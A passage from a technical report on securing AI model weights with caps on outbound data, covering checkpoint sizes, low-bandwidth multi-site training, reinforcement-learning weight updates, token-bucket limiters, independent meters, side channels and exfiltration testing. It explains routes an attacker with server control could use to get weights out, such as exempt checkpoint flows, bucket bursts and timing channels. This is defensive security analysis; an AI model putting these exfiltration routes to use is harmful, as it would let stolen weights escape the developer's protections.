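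A fingerprint is a short number calculated from the entire log. Changing any earlier entry changes the fingerprint, so auditors who keep a copy of the fingerprint outside the servers can tell whether someone has altered the log since. Sending the fingerprint uses very little outbound data, but it can't reveal an entry that was false when it was first written.

These methods work well together. The reference site could keep full logs on a separate server inside the boundary and send out only fixed-format alerts and fingerprints, which would use about 0.003% of its 1 TB cap. The security team would receive alerts outside the boundary but go inside to investigate them. Anthropic's ASL-3 measures include central logging of security events with automated analysis. If such a system covers a whole company, it probably sits outside the boundary, so the events it receives from the weight servers would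 count toward the cap.

### How large checkpoints are and how often developers save them

Training a large model takes weeks or months, and hardware often fails along the way. Developers therefore save checkpoints, so that a failure costs only the work done since the last one. A checkpoint is much larger than the finished model because it includes the working numbers of the optimizer, the program that adjusts the weights. Han, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *TierCheck*, count 14 bytes per parameter for a common training setup:

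- 2 bytes for the weight at 16 bits
- 4 bytes for a more precise copy of the weight
- 8 bytes for two running averages that guide the next adjustment

A trillion-parameter model therefore needs 14 TB per checkpoint. At the reference site's cap of 1 TB a day, sending one checkpoint out would take 14 days, even if the site sent nothing to users during that time.

Other published checkpoint sizes are similar. *BitSnap* (2025) gives 2.3 TB for GPT-3, or about 13 bytes for each of its 175 billion parameters. MLCommons, an industry group that runs benchmarks, puts a trillion-parameter checkpoint at 15 TB, including 13.2 TB for the optimizer. Slides from OpenSFS (2026) give 18 TB for the same benchmark. *DataStates-LLM* (2026) points out that training needs the optimizer's numbers to restart properly, so the developer can't leave them out to save space.

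Developers handle these files with very fast storage close to the GPUs. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta trained Llama 3 with storage that could take in 2 TB per second continuously and 7 TB per second at peak, but bursts of checkpoint data still briefly saturated it. At 2 TB per second, a 14 TB checkpoint saves in seven seconds, about 170,000 times faster than it could cross the reference site's boundary.

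*Optimizing Checkpoint Bandwidth for LLM Training* (Lockwood, 2025) is a more recent study of 85,000 checkpoints by the storage company VAST Data. In one training run, a checkpoint reached shared storage every 40 minutes and took 3.6 minutes to copy. The next table compares that run with the run on Lablup's cluster and with two estimates from MLCommons.

| Training run | Checkpoint size | Time between checkpoints | Data per day |
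|---|---|---|---|
| 102 billion parameters (Lablup, measured) | 1.2 TB | 2.2 hours | 13 TB |
| 800 billion parameters (Lockwood, measured) | 11 TB | 40 minutes | 400 TB |
| 1 trillion parameters, 16,000 GPUs (MLCommons, estimated) | 15 TB | 9.3 minutes | 2.3 PB |
| 1 trillion parameters, 100,000 GPUs (MLCommons, estimated) | 15 TB | 1.5 minutes | 14.5 PB |

Lockwood inferred the 800 billion parameters from the checkpoint's size by assuming 14 bytes per parameter, so that run doesn't independently confirm the figure. MLCommons based its estimates on how often hardware would fail in larger clusters. In *Take a Break*, a talk for the memory maker Micron, Mazzie (2026) goes further, estimating 2,000 to 2,500 checkpoints a day for 100,000 GPUs.

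The estimates are much higher than the measurements partly because most checkpoints never reach shared storage. Lockwood concluded that developers save frequent checkpoints on the training servers and copy only some of them elsewhere. Han and colleagues, for example, designed a system that keeps recent changes in each server's memory in case a program crashes, and in a neighboring server's memory in case the whole server fails. It needs separate storage only when an entire rack of servers fails, which is rare. That storage can be in the same building, so none of these copies has to cross the boundary.

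Compression doesn't change this conclusion. *BitSnap* shrinks the weights in a checkpoint sixteenfold and the optimizer state twofold. If 2 TB of the 14 TB is weights, about 6 TB would remain, which would still take six days to send out. *LayerCheck* (2026) saves only some of a model's layers each time. In tests on small models, it reduced the total data by up to 22.6 times compared with an earlier method. Even with that reduction, a run that produces 500 TB of checkpoints a day would still produce 22 TB a day.

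### Why exempting checkpoints defeats the cap

A developer whose checkpoint storage is in another building might want to exempt that traffic from the cap. In most other exempt flows, an attacker has to disguise the weights as something else, such as measurements or log entries. Checkpoint traffic normally contains the weights, so its size and contents would not look suspicious. Lockwood found that checkpoints moved to shared storage at 50 to 200 GB per second. At those speeds, the reference site's 1 TB file would leave in 5 to 20 seconds. Most of a checkpoint is optimizer data, which a thief would not need and could leave out.

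Limiting the exemption to one destination helps only if the storage there is as well protected as the training servers. In effect, the boundary now includes the second building, so the developer also needs a cap on everything that leaves that building. Encrypting the checkpoints protects them from a thief who breaks into the storage, but not from an attacker who controls the training servers and can encrypt the data with their own key.

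Exemptions also tend to accumulate, because each one solves an immediate problem for some team. In May 2025, Anthropic was still working on "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses" across its security controls. To keep track of exemptions, a developer can list every exempt flow, its highest possible rate and how long it would take to send out a 2-bit copy of the weights at that rate. The fastest exempt flow determines the actual minimum time needed to steal the weights from the site.

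### Backups and delivery to other sites

Storage inside the boundary protects against failed servers, but not against a fire that destroys the building. To recover from a fire, the developer needs a copy elsewhere, and there are two main ways to move it there without making a permanent exception to the cap.

One option is a separate network link that stays physically disconnected until two people approve a transfer. At 10 gigabits per second, sending a 1 TB file would take 13 minutes, and a 14 TB checkpoint about three hours. Anthropic already requires employees who want access to its weights to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the access expires automatically. A compromised server could still send unapproved data once the link is open, so the link needs its own volume limit and must lead only to another protected site.

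The other way is to carry the data on an encrypted drive, as the SL5 draft requires for large transfers. Thiergart and colleagues don't allow direct network links between enclaves, but they leave open whether encryption could make long-distance links safe enough. In tests that Mazzie presented, a 60 TB drive saved checkpoint data at 5.8 GB per second. At that speed, a 14 TB checkpoint would take about 40 minutes to save, and the drive could hold four of them.

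A drive that holds four checkpoints is also easy to steal. The developer can reduce the risk by sending the key separately and splitting it so that no one person can unlock the drive. Thiergart and colleagues suggest splitting keys between two people for operations on weights, and require at least one of them to hold the highest clearance in their scheme. RAND's SL5 option caps outbound data at 50 GB a month, including data on physical media, so a single 14 TB backup would use up 23 years' allowance. A developer following that option would have to keep its backups within the isolated network, perhaps in a second building that meets the same requirements.

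New models need the same kind of route. Weights sent to an inference site count as outbound traffic only for the site that trained them. A training site that sends a new 1 TB model to ten inference sites every month would upload an average of 333 GB a day. Without these deliveries, a training site with no customers could have a very low cap, such as 1.4 GB a day. At that rate, sending the model to one site would take about two years. Greenblatt proposed training in a separate data center with even stricter upload limits, then physically moving the weights to the inference site.

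If a developer prefers to deliver weights over a network, the receiving site can accept them through a one-way link, so an attacker there can't use that connection to send data out. Greenblatt suggested physically one-way cables for inbound data in general, but was unsure how easy they would be to build. The receiver can't request missing pieces over such a link, so the sender has to include redundant data or send the file more than once.

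An inference site has no routine reason to send weights anywhere. If it loses its copy, the training site can send another drive, and if a new model is faulty, staff can switch back to an older one kept on site. Drives are less practical for sharing weight updates when several sites train the same model, because the sites may need to exchange data far more often than couriers can carry it.

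## Training across several sites under a cap

A cap at the edge of a building doesn't affect training that takes place entirely inside it, because the machines exchange their huge amounts of data over the building's own network. If a developer spreads one training run over two buildings, the same data has to cross the boundary and counts toward the cap.

### What the sites have to exchange

In ordinary training, each group of machines holds a copy of the model and works through different text. At every step, each group calculates a gradient, which is a small correction for every weight. The groups average their gradients and apply the result, so all the copies stay identical.

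A gradient has one number per weight, so it is about as large as the model. For a trillion weights at 2 bytes each, that is 2 TB. At the reference site's cap of 1 TB a day, sending one gradient to a second site would take two days, even if the site sent nothing to users. Ordinary training exchanges gradients every few seconds. If a step takes 10 seconds, a run of 100,000 steps takes about 12 days in one building, but it would take almost 550 years across two buildings under this cap.

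### Exchanging less often and in fewer bits

Developers have wanted to train across distant sites for reasons unrelated to security, such as the difficulty of powering and cooling so many chips in one place. The best-known method is DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication, which Arthur Douillard and others introduced in 2023. It works in rounds:

1. All sites start from the same weights.
2. Each site trains alone on its own data, for perhaps 100 steps.
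3. Each site subtracts its new weights from the starting ones, and the sites average these differences.
4. Each site uses the average to update the starting weights, with a second optimizer that also takes earlier rounds into account.

DiLoCo cuts the traffic a hundredfold with 100 steps in a round, but each exchange is still as large as the model, and the machines sit idle until it finishes. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) makes three changes. The sites exchange one part of the model at a time, which lowers the peak traffic, and they keep training while the data travels. They also round each difference to 4 bits before sending it.

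Douillard and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 25 billion tokens using both the ordinary method and Streaming DiLoCo. The ordinary method exchanged 441 TB of data and Streaming DiLoCo 1.1 TB, 400 times less. The loss, a measure of prediction error, was 2.67 with the ordinary method and 2.66 with Streaming DiLoCo. Over a simulated link of 1 gigabit per second, the run would have taken 109 hours with the ordinary method and 53 minutes with Streaming DiLoCo. But the model takes up only 2 GB at 16 bits per parameter, so even the reduced traffic was 550 times the size of the model.

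The main 2026 version, described in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026), is designed mostly to survive hardware failures. The sites no longer wait for one another. At each step, a coordinating program collects one of 24 parts of the model, averages the versions it has received and sends the result back, so the whole model passes through the program every 24 steps. Douillard (2026) reported in *Decoupled DiLoCo*, a summary of the work, that in a simulation with eight data centers and a 5-billion-parameter model, this method needed 0.84 gigabits per second, compared with 198 for ordinary training. Models trained this way averaged 64.1% on a set of benchmarks, compared with 64.4% for ordinary training.

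Google also trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. The run finished more than 20 times faster than ordinary training would have over the same links, though the paper calls the comparison "somewhat contrived" because a developer planning ordinary training would have arranged faster links. At 2 gigabits per second, all 24 GB of the model's weights could leave a site in 96 seconds.

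Much slower links are a problem even for small models. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) gives results for 100 megabits per second, close to the reference site's average of 93. At that speed, DiLoCo spent only 36% of its time computing, and letting the sites train for five more steps during each exchange made no difference. The paper's own method only approximately synchronizes the sites' weights, partly in the background. It kept the machines busier, but the largest model tested had about a billion parameters, a thousandth of the reference model's size.

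### Why a protective cap also blocks the exchange

The thief and the training run both have to move roughly one number per parameter across the same boundary. That gives a simple relation:

time per exchange = minimum theft time × (bits exchanged per parameter ÷ bits per parameter in the smallest usable copy)

Streaming DiLoCo exchanges 4 bits per parameter, while a skilled thief could probably use a copy with only 2. Under the same cap, each exchange therefore takes twice as long as the theft. At 36 GB a day, stealing a 2-bit copy takes a week and each exchange takes two weeks. Changing the model's size doesn't help, because both times are proportional to the number of parameters.

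The next table applies this to a trillion-parameter model at two sites, assuming 10-second steps. The last row is a hypothetical method that sends only 1% of the differences, at about 10 bits each for the value and its position.

| Method | Data per exchange | Rate needed | One exchange at 36 GB a day | Theft of a 2-bit copy at the rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, every step | 2 TB | 1,600 Gbit/s | 56 days | About 1 second |
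| DiLoCo, every 100 steps at 16 bits | 2 TB | 16 Gbit/s | 56 days | 2 minutes |
| Streaming DiLoCo, every 100 steps at 4 bits | 500 GB | 4 Gbit/s | 14 days | 8 minutes |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, every 24 steps at 4 bits | 500 GB | 17 Gbit/s | 14 days | 2 minutes |
| Largest 1% of differences, every 100 steps | 12.5 GB | 0.1 Gbit/s | 8 hours | 5.6 hours |

None of these methods fits under the 36 GB cap. To exchange data every 100 steps, the sites could send only 0.0033 bits per parameter, about 1/1,200 of what Streaming DiLoCo sends. Coarser rounding cannot reduce the data that far. When Douillard, Rush and colleagues rounded the differences in a 2-billion-parameter model to 4 bits, the loss rose by only 0.09%, but it rose by 32% at 2 bits and 83% at 1 bit. A finished model can apparently be rounded more coarsely than the differences used to train it.

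Sending fewer values is more promising. *Heterogeneous Low-Bandwidth Pre-Training of LLMs* (2026) describes SparseLoCo, in which each site sends only its largest differences and adds the rest to the next round's differences. The table's hypothetical 1% version would need slightly more than the reference site's full cap of 1 TB a day. A training site with no customers might be able to send that much, but at that rate a thief could take a 2-bit copy of the weights in under six hours.

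The sites could also exchange less often. Under a cap of 36 GB a day, sites making a 4-bit exchange every 14 days would run 120,000 steps between exchanges, more than the entire run in the earlier example. They would in effect be training separate models. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) notes that even at ordinary intervals, DiLoCo reduces communication but combines the sites' work less well.

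### What the exchanged data is worth to a thief

An attacker who taps the link between two sites may not need to break into either. If Decoupled DiLoCo's coordinating program runs in a different building from the training machines, the link carries the weights themselves, and recording 24 steps would give the attacker a complete copy. The other versions send only differences, but an attacker who recorded every averaged difference, and knew the starting weights and the optimizer's settings, could repeat the updates to reconstruct the current model. The starting weights are usually random numbers that a program generates from a short seed, so they may be easy to steal.

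Encrypting the link stops an outsider from reading the traffic. But if the developer exempts that traffic from the cap, an attacker who controls the training servers can send weights instead of differences, as they could with exempt checkpoints.

Differences are most valuable to a thief who already has an older version of the model. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) cites earlier work which found that reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, changes only 5 to 30% of a model's parameters. If it changed 5% of the reference model's parameters, the new values would take up 50 GB at 8 bits each, and their positions about another 36 GB. A thief with the earlier version could reconstruct the finished model exactly from these 86 GB, which would take 2.4 days to send at 36 GB a day. A 2-bit copy of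 the whole model would take a week. The same applies if the developer started from an open model, which anyone can download. In either case, the cap has to be based on the size of the difference.

### Fresh weights for reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model writes practice answers, a program scores them, and the training machines adjust the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. *NeMo-DCR* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that writing the answers takes over 70% of the time when the model works as an agent. This step also suits different hardware, so developers often use separate machines for it, sometimes in other data centers. The answers come back as text, which is a small amount of data, but the training site has to send out new weights after every step, or the other machines will keep using an outdated model.

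Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model, *INTELLECT-2*, over the public internet. Contributors' machines around the world generated the practice answers, and relay servers sent them each new version of the weights. Each 62 GB copy took 14 minutes on average to arrive, so the machines kept generating answers with slightly older weights in the meantime. Secrecy wasn't a concern because the team published the model, but a developer who used this method with a secret model would give every contributor a complete copy.

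Later systems send only the weights that have changed, and few change at each step because of rounding. Machines that generate answers commonly store each weight in the 16-bit format BF16, which keeps about eight significant binary digits. A weight of 0.1 has to move by roughly 0.0004 before its stored value changes, but a typical step moves it by about 0.000003. The training machines keep a more precise copy in which these small movements accumulate, so the BF16 value may change only after a hundred steps or more.

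Miahi and Belilovsky found that in five models with up to 7 billion parameters, about 99% of the stored values stayed the same from one training step to the next. Sending only the new values reduced each update for a 7-billion-parameter model from 14 GB to 108 MB, and the receiving machines ended up with exactly the same weights as the trainer. *AuroraRL* (2026) reports a similar size for an 8-billion-parameter model, whose 202 MB update traveled between the US and Canada in under five seconds.

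Jiang and colleagues tested this approach on much larger models. Sending a full copy of a trillion-parameter model between two regions of Amazon's cloud took 87.5 minutes. In real training runs on six models, 0.6 to 1.2% of values changed at each of the first five steps, though the rate later rose to about 2% in two of them. In a stress test where 3% of values changed, the update for a 120-billion-parameter model was 2.4% of the full size. The next table scales these results to a trillion parameters at 16 bits.

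| What the training site sends | Size | At 1 TB a day | At 36 GB a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the weights | 2 TB | 2 days | 56 days |
| Changes, at Jiang and colleagues' 2.4% | 48 GB | 69 minutes | 32 hours |
| Changes, at Miahi and Belilovsky's ratio of 1 to 130 | 15 GB | 22 minutes | 10 hours |

These transfer times are manageable because reinforcement learning steps are long. Jiang and colleagues cite a measurement for Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter open model, in which writing the practice answers took 12,202 seconds, or 87% of a step, so a full step took about 3.9 hours. Under a cap of 1 TB a day, either kind of update would arrive well within that time.

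Under a cap of 36 GB a day, the training site would have to combine several steps into one update. This saves data because a weight that changes repeatedly only has to be sent once. Miahi and Belilovsky found that under 2% of values differed between versions eight steps apart, only about twice as many as after one step. At that rate, an eight-step update would take about 31 GB. Eight steps at Kimi K2's pace last 31 hours, and the cap allows 47 GB in that time, so the update fits. If the larger models' change rate of 2% per step also doubled over eight steps, the update would probably be too big.

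The practice answers would lag behind the trainer by more than the eight steps that Miahi and Belilovsky cite as the recommended limit, because the update takes most of a day to arrive. Their measurements also come from small models trained on mathematics, and nobody appears to have tried training this way under such a tight cap.

A developer can reduce outbound data by sending each update once, to a relay in the receiving building. In one of Jiang and colleagues' two designs, every receiving server instead fetches its own copy from shared storage. If that storage is inside the training site's boundary, eight servers use eight times as much outbound capacity as a single relay. The cap also has to leave some room for failures, because resending an update took about 1.6 times as much data as the first attempt.

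Unlike checkpoints, these updates can stay under the cap. An attacker who controlled the training site and replaced every update with stolen weights would still need a week to send a 2-bit copy. However, the receiving site needs the same protection because it holds the whole model.

### The SL5 draft and the courier

The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues rules out network links for training across sites. It requires each weight enclave to sit in a single facility, so sites training the same model would have to exchange large updates on encrypted drives. The draft says that training across sites "may prove infeasible" under these rules, or may need very different methods from today's.

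The ban on links depends on whether encryption can secure a long-distance connection against the most capable states, and the draft lists this among its most important open questions. Thiergart and colleagues do, however, accept such links between facilities in the wider SL5 network, with two devices from different suppliers at each connection. They ask for evidence that might change the rule for enclaves, and for ways to train across sites if the rule stays. Their one example, which they call speculative, is reinforcement learning at several sites that exchange gradients once a day on physical media.

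A courier carrying 100 TB once a day would move an average of 9.3 gigabits per second, a hundred times the reference site's cap and more than twice what Streaming DiLoCo needs in the table above. Two of the drives that Mazzie tested would hold that much data and take about 2.4 hours to fill.

The difficulty is delay, because data that is ready just after the courier leaves waits up to a day for the next trip, and then has to travel and be unloaded. Each exchange in DiLoCo also depends on the result of the one before, so the sites can't send several together. They get one exchange a day, which needs only 2 of the 100 TB. With 10-second steps, they would train apart for 8,640 steps at a time. Douillard and colleagues found that the loss barely changed when an exchange took up to 10 steps to arrive, and advised a limit of five. Courier exchange therefore looks unworkable for the main stage of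 training, although it would suit one-time transfers, such as the full copy of the weights and optimizer numbers that a site needs to join a run.

Reinforcement learning suits the courier better. At Kimi K2's pace, a run completes only about six steps a day. Miahi and Belilovsky trained models with four groups of machines that exchanged differences every four or eight steps, the longest intervals they found stable. They sent only the differences large enough to affect the stored weights, which reduced each exchange for the 7-billion-parameter model from 30.5 GB to 1.77 GB. The results matched DiLoCo's by the end of training.

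That is still about 1.9 bits per parameter, or 230 GB for a trillion parameters. Sending that much data at 36 GB a day would take more than six days, but it fits easily on one drive. The daily exchange in the SL5 draft is therefore plausible for models whose training steps each take hours, if the method works at that size. If faster hardware cut the step to one hour, there would be 24 steps between daily exchanges, three times the longest interval that Miahi and Belilovsky found stable.

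## Enforcing the cap and testing that it holds

The theft times calculated so far are valid only if the cap holds even when an attacker controls the servers. Whether it holds depends on which device limits the traffic and who can change its settings.

### Where to put the limit

Data passes through several pieces of equipment on its way out of a building, and a developer can put a limit on any of them.

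| Where the limit sits | What an attacker needs to lift it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Software on each server | Administrator control of that server | A thief who can read the weights may already have this |
| The server's network card | Control of the card's own software or the system that configures it | Covers only one server |
| A switch or gateway at the boundary | A login to the device or the system that manages it | Staff can change the setting remotely |
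| A link that cannot carry more | Physical access to the equipment | Limits speed but not daily volume |

Software on the server can limit traffic accurately. *SNAS* (Sharma, Muralidhar and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Snowflake, a data company, has run for two years. Snowflake's customers run their own programs on its servers, each inside a sandbox that isolates it from the rest of the machine. A small program in the server's operating system sets the earliest time each outgoing packet can leave, and makes that time later if the customer is sending too fast. This kept traffic within 2% of the chosen rate, compared with 8% for a standard Linux limiter. At the reference site, a rate 2% too high would shorten a one-day theft by about half an hour, and a rate 8% too high would shorten it by almost two hours.

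A bigger problem for protecting weights is that Snowflake's limiter runs on the server itself. A customer's program can't reach it from inside the sandbox, but an intruder who takes over the whole server can. Sharma and colleagues expect attackers to take over some servers, so all traffic also goes through separate machines that check its destination against a digitally signed policy. They report no forbidden traffic getting past both checks. However, they describe these machines checking destinations but don't mention them limiting speed. A thief who controlled a server and had an account with a permitted outside service might be able to send data to that service at full speed.

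Limiters are also hard to maintain on many servers. ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, used the same departure-time method as Snowflake. *Net-P4ct* (Chen, Cui and colleagues, 2026) reports that ByteDance had more than 50 versions of the Linux kernel in use, and that on some of them, a bug gave packets departure times so far in the future that they couldn't leave. In another incident, engineers limited one service to 100 megabits per second, and its waiting packets filled a queue that other services shared, which made some servers unreachable.

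ByteDance's limiters also missed traffic that didn't start on its own servers. In one region, such traffic made up a third of the peak traffic entering the company's long-distance network. ByteDance moved the control to the switches that all traffic must cross to enter that network.

An intruder on a server can't directly change the settings of a switch at the boundary, but the switch's administrators can, and so can anyone who steals their passwords. Administrators set a port's outbound limit in the switch's software configuration, according to Nokia's *Rate Limiting*, a guide for network engineers. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues requires hardware to enforce the cap. An ordinary switch might not meet that requirement if a remote command can raise its limit.

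A gateway can also require every message that leaves an inference server to match a request that came in, a "one-in-one-out" rule that Rinberg and colleagues recommend. A thief would then have to keep sending requests from outside, which would leave a trail of accounts to investigate. The gateway can also replace each packet's headers so that a compromised server can't hide data in them.

### Why the total needs a limit

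If each server had its own cap of 1 GB a day, a thief who controlled 10,000 servers could split the 1 TB weights file among them and send it all out in 2.4 hours.

Demand is rarely spread evenly, so a single limit on the link that all the servers share works better than a lower cap on each server. Capping each server at 100 MB would also hold the total to 1 TB a day, but busy servers would run out while others had allowance to spare. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), a paper on monitoring how data centers use their AI chips, also favors measuring traffic where the whole cluster connects to the outside.

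Many sites have two outside links in case one fails. If each link has the full 1 TB allowance so that it can take over from the other, a thief can use both and copy the weights out in half the time. The two limiters must therefore share one count or each have half the allowance.

Brown and colleagues suggest restricting transfers between components inside the building, which could make it harder to gather the weights on one machine. But the servers that run a large model exchange data at very high speed, and the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* finds that the networks connecting AI chips have no points where a developer could inspect or block traffic. Developers should therefore design the outer cap on the assumption that a thief already has a complete copy of the weights just inside the boundary.

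### The token bucket

Most limiters have to allow short bursts of traffic. The usual method is called a token bucket, although its tokens are units of permission to send data and have nothing to do with a language model's tokens. The University of South Carolina's *Lab 5* (2019), a networking exercise for students, explains how it works:

1. The bucket holds permission to send up to b bytes.
2. New permission arrives at a steady rate of r bytes per second. Once the bucket is full, any more is lost.
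3. When a packet is ready to leave, the limiter subtracts its size from the bucket and sends it.
4. If too little permission remains, the limiter drops the packet, holds it in a queue or sends it with a mark.

If the limiter drops or holds the excess, at most b + r·t bytes can leave in any period of length t.

The reference site sends 1 TB a day, or about 42 GB an hour on average. During its four peak hours it sends 125 GB an hour, or 500 GB in total. The bucket refills at the average rate, which adds only 167 GB of allowance in that time, so the other 333 GB must already be in the bucket when the peak starts. Users need only 25 GB an hour for the remaining 20 hours, so the bucket refills just in time for the next peak.

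A thief who finds the bucket full can send 333 GB immediately and then 42 GB an hour, so the whole 1 TB file takes 16 hours instead of 24. A 2-bit copy is only 250 GB, less than the bucket holds, so it could leave in 200 seconds over a 10-gigabit-per-second link.

The developer can prevent such a fast theft by adding a second, much smaller bucket that limits the speed of bursts. If this bucket limits traffic to the site's normal peak of 278 megabits per second, the 2-bit copy takes two hours to send and the full file still takes 16.

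An ordinary token bucket allows bursts but doesn't strictly limit the daily total, so the developer needs a separate limit on daily volume. The reference site's bucket, for example, would allow 1.33 TB in the first 24 hours. A comment on *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* recommended token buckets for both allowing bursts and enforcing a hard limit over a longer period, such as a day.

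The daily limit works better if it covers any 24-hour period than if it resets at a fixed time. If it resets just before the evening peak, a thief who starts then has a full bucket and a new 1 TB allowance, and can still finish in 16 hours. With a limit of 1 TB in any 24-hour period, replies to users over the past day have already used the whole allowance, so new data can leave only as older traffic drops out of the count. Sending the full file then takes 24 hours, even if the thief blocks every reply to users.

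| Limits at the reference site | Full file (1 TB) | 2-bit copy (250 GB) |
|---|---|---|
| Peak speed only | 8 hours | 2 hours |
| Token bucket only, on a 10-gigabit link | 16 hours | 200 seconds |
| Token bucket and peak speed | 16 hours | 2 hours |
| The same, plus 1 TB in any 24 hours | 24 hours | 2 hours |

The volume limit doesn't help protect the smaller copy if the thief takes over the link at the start of the peak. Outside the peak, the limit would make stealing that copy take up to ten hours.

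The token bucket and speed limit also don't stop a thief who takes the 2-bit copy in two and a half hours using only spare off-peak capacity. If the theft ends just as the peak begins, the bucket has only 83 GB left, which runs out an hour into the peak. Replies don't start to slow down until then.

An alarm based on the bucket's level would give an earlier warning. The level follows a predictable daily pattern, and this theft pushes it 100 GB further below normal every hour. An alarm set at 50 GB below normal would go off after 30 minutes, leaving the security team two hours to cut the connection.

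### Physical limits and independent meters

The simplest cap is a cable or port whose top speed is the limit, but common network ports come in a few fixed speeds, such as 10 megabits, 100 megabits and 1 gigabit per second. To handle its peak of 278 megabits per second, the reference site needs either a 1-gigabit port, which could carry the full file in 2.2 hours, or three 100-megabit ports, which together would take 7.4 hours.

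A slow port becomes more useful once the developer has reduced the site's outbound traffic. If the site sent 36 GB a day with the same daily pattern, its traffic would peak at almost exactly 10 megabits per second. With a 10-megabit port, stealing a 2-bit copy of the weights would take at least 2.3 days, even if every other limit failed. With a working cap on daily volume, it would take a week.

Greenblatt's post for Redwood Research recommended such a slow link as a backstop and described a building designed around it. People, electricity and data cables would all enter through one opening in thick concrete walls, and a metal shield would block radio signals. With one route for the cables, the developer would have only one place to guard and measure. Staff would work in groups and watch one another, and guards would search them as they left.

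Optical splitters on the outgoing fiber would send part of the light to several separate meters. Each meter only needs to count data, so it can be a simple device with a screen and no internet connection. Greenblatt suggested making some of the meters with entirely different manufacturing processes, in case someone had hidden a backdoor in the usual hardware. An attacker would then have to corrupt every meter to hide a large transfer.

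Meters of this kind can reveal a theft but can't stop it unless they control a switch that cuts the link. If any one of three meters can trip the switch, a single faulty meter can take the service down. Requiring two meters to trip it prevents that, but an attacker who corrupts two can then keep the link open. The developer could also route all traffic through two limiters in series, each from a different supplier, as the SL5 draft requires for encryption devices between facilities. The draft leaves open how to provide backups for encryption devices that block traffic when they fail.

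Governments already protect classified networks with data diodes, the kind of one-way link that Greenblatt suggested for inbound data. According to guidance from GCSB, New Zealand's signals intelligence agency, a diode requires separate paths for incoming and outgoing data. The reference site could receive prompts and software through a fast inbound diode and send replies through a slow outbound one. It would then have to limit and measure only the outbound path.

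RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) applies this approach to facilities meant to reach SL5. It combines diodes, strict separation between systems, and mathematical proofs that critical components behave as intended. RAND concludes that developers could build these facilities now with proven technology. But the facilities would have limited connectivity, fixed software and little physical access for staff, so RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects rather than for general use.

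### Signals that the meters miss

A server can also send information through the timing of its packets, which a meter that counts bytes would miss. At its average rate, the reference site sends about 7,700 full-size packets a second. If a thief could hide one bit in the timing of each, a 2-bit copy of the weights would take about eight years to send out. Finer control over the timing could carry more bits per packet. A separate device that sends packets at regular intervals would remove most of this signal, as long as the attacker can't control that device too. Greenblatt similarly warned that protecting one meter from tampering may not be enough if an attacker controls the computers that operate the cable.

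Hardware can also leak information through radio waves, sound, vibration or changes in power use. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) surveys these routes and argues that the defender doesn't have to close them completely. At 5 kilobits per second, sending out the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model at 8 bits each would take more than three years. The reference site's 1 TB file would take about 50 years, and a 2-bit copy of it would take about 13. The argument doesn't hold for small files such as a 100 MB adapter, which would take less than two days.

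MIRI expects that shielding, jamming, sensors and surprise inspections could hold leaks to roughly this level for less than 1% of the cost of the computers. The estimate comes from three weeks of research rather than a working installation. It applies to a data center whose owner has agreed to outside monitoring and loses if inspectors catch it cheating even once. A thief who has already obtained the weights may not care about getting caught, so a developer can rely less on deterrence.

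### What happens at the limit

A limiter that queues excess packets delays replies, and one that drops them forces the servers to resend them or give up. Marking excess packets helps share a network fairly but doesn't enforce a cap. The ByteDance system that Chen and colleagues describe, for example, gives a service's excess traffic lower priority, but that traffic can still leave whenever the network has room.

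Disconnecting the site gives the strongest protection, but it also lets an attacker shut down the service by deliberately reaching the limit. The reference site could queue packets during short bursts, alert staff when the bucket falls too far below its usual level, drop everything above the daily volume limit, and disconnect only when there are clear signs of tampering, such as different readings from two meters.

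The limiter also needs to block traffic when it fails. If it let everything through when it lost power, an attacker could get around the cap by cutting the power. When one of Snowflake's outer checking machines fails, its connections break and customers have to reconnect through another, but no traffic gets past the check.

No one should be able to raise the cap alone or from inside the boundary. Snowflake's servers can't rewrite their own network policies because a separate service holds the keys used to sign those policies. A developer could protect its cap similarly with a limiter that accepts a new setting only if two authorized people have signed it. If hardware sets the cap, raising it could require two people to go to the building and replace a part.

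In an emergency, such as a sudden jump in demand, an engineer may want to double the cap and sort out the details later. Approving a fixed extra volume is safer. A one-time addition of 100 GB allows at most 100 GB extra, while doubling a cap of 1 TB per day allows an extra 1 TB every day until someone lowers it.

### Testing the cap

The SL5 draft bases its cap on SC-7(10), a control in the US government's NIST SP 800-53 catalog. The control requires organizations to prevent data theft and to run "exfiltration tests", which are attempts to get data out. Each organization chooses how often to test, and Thiergart and colleagues don't suggest a schedule. A developer could test at regular intervals and after any change to the network.

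Testers should have the same access as a serious intruder, including administrator control of many servers at once. They can fill files on those servers with random numbers, 250 GB in total to match a 2-bit copy of the weights, and try to send them to an outside machine. This puts no real weights at risk, and the outside machine can measure how much data got out without relying on the limiter.

Small tests can be misleading. Under the reference site's limits, a 10 GB file would leave in about five minutes whether or not the daily limit worked. A test from one server doesn't show whether the limit on all servers' combined traffic works. Testing the daily limit requires sending data for more than 24 hours, which would crowd out replies to users, so the developer may need to run this test on a duplicate of the boundary equipment.

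The measured speed should be slightly below the limit, partly because packet headers use some of the allowance. In the University of South Carolina exercise, a limit of 10 gigabits per second produced a measured speed of about 9.5. A speed above the limit means the cap has failed or the data is leaving by another route.

Testers should also restart the limiter, disconnect one of the outside links and turn off a meter. If the reference site's bucket starts full after every restart, a thief who can trigger restarts can send out another 333 GB each time.

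### Common faults

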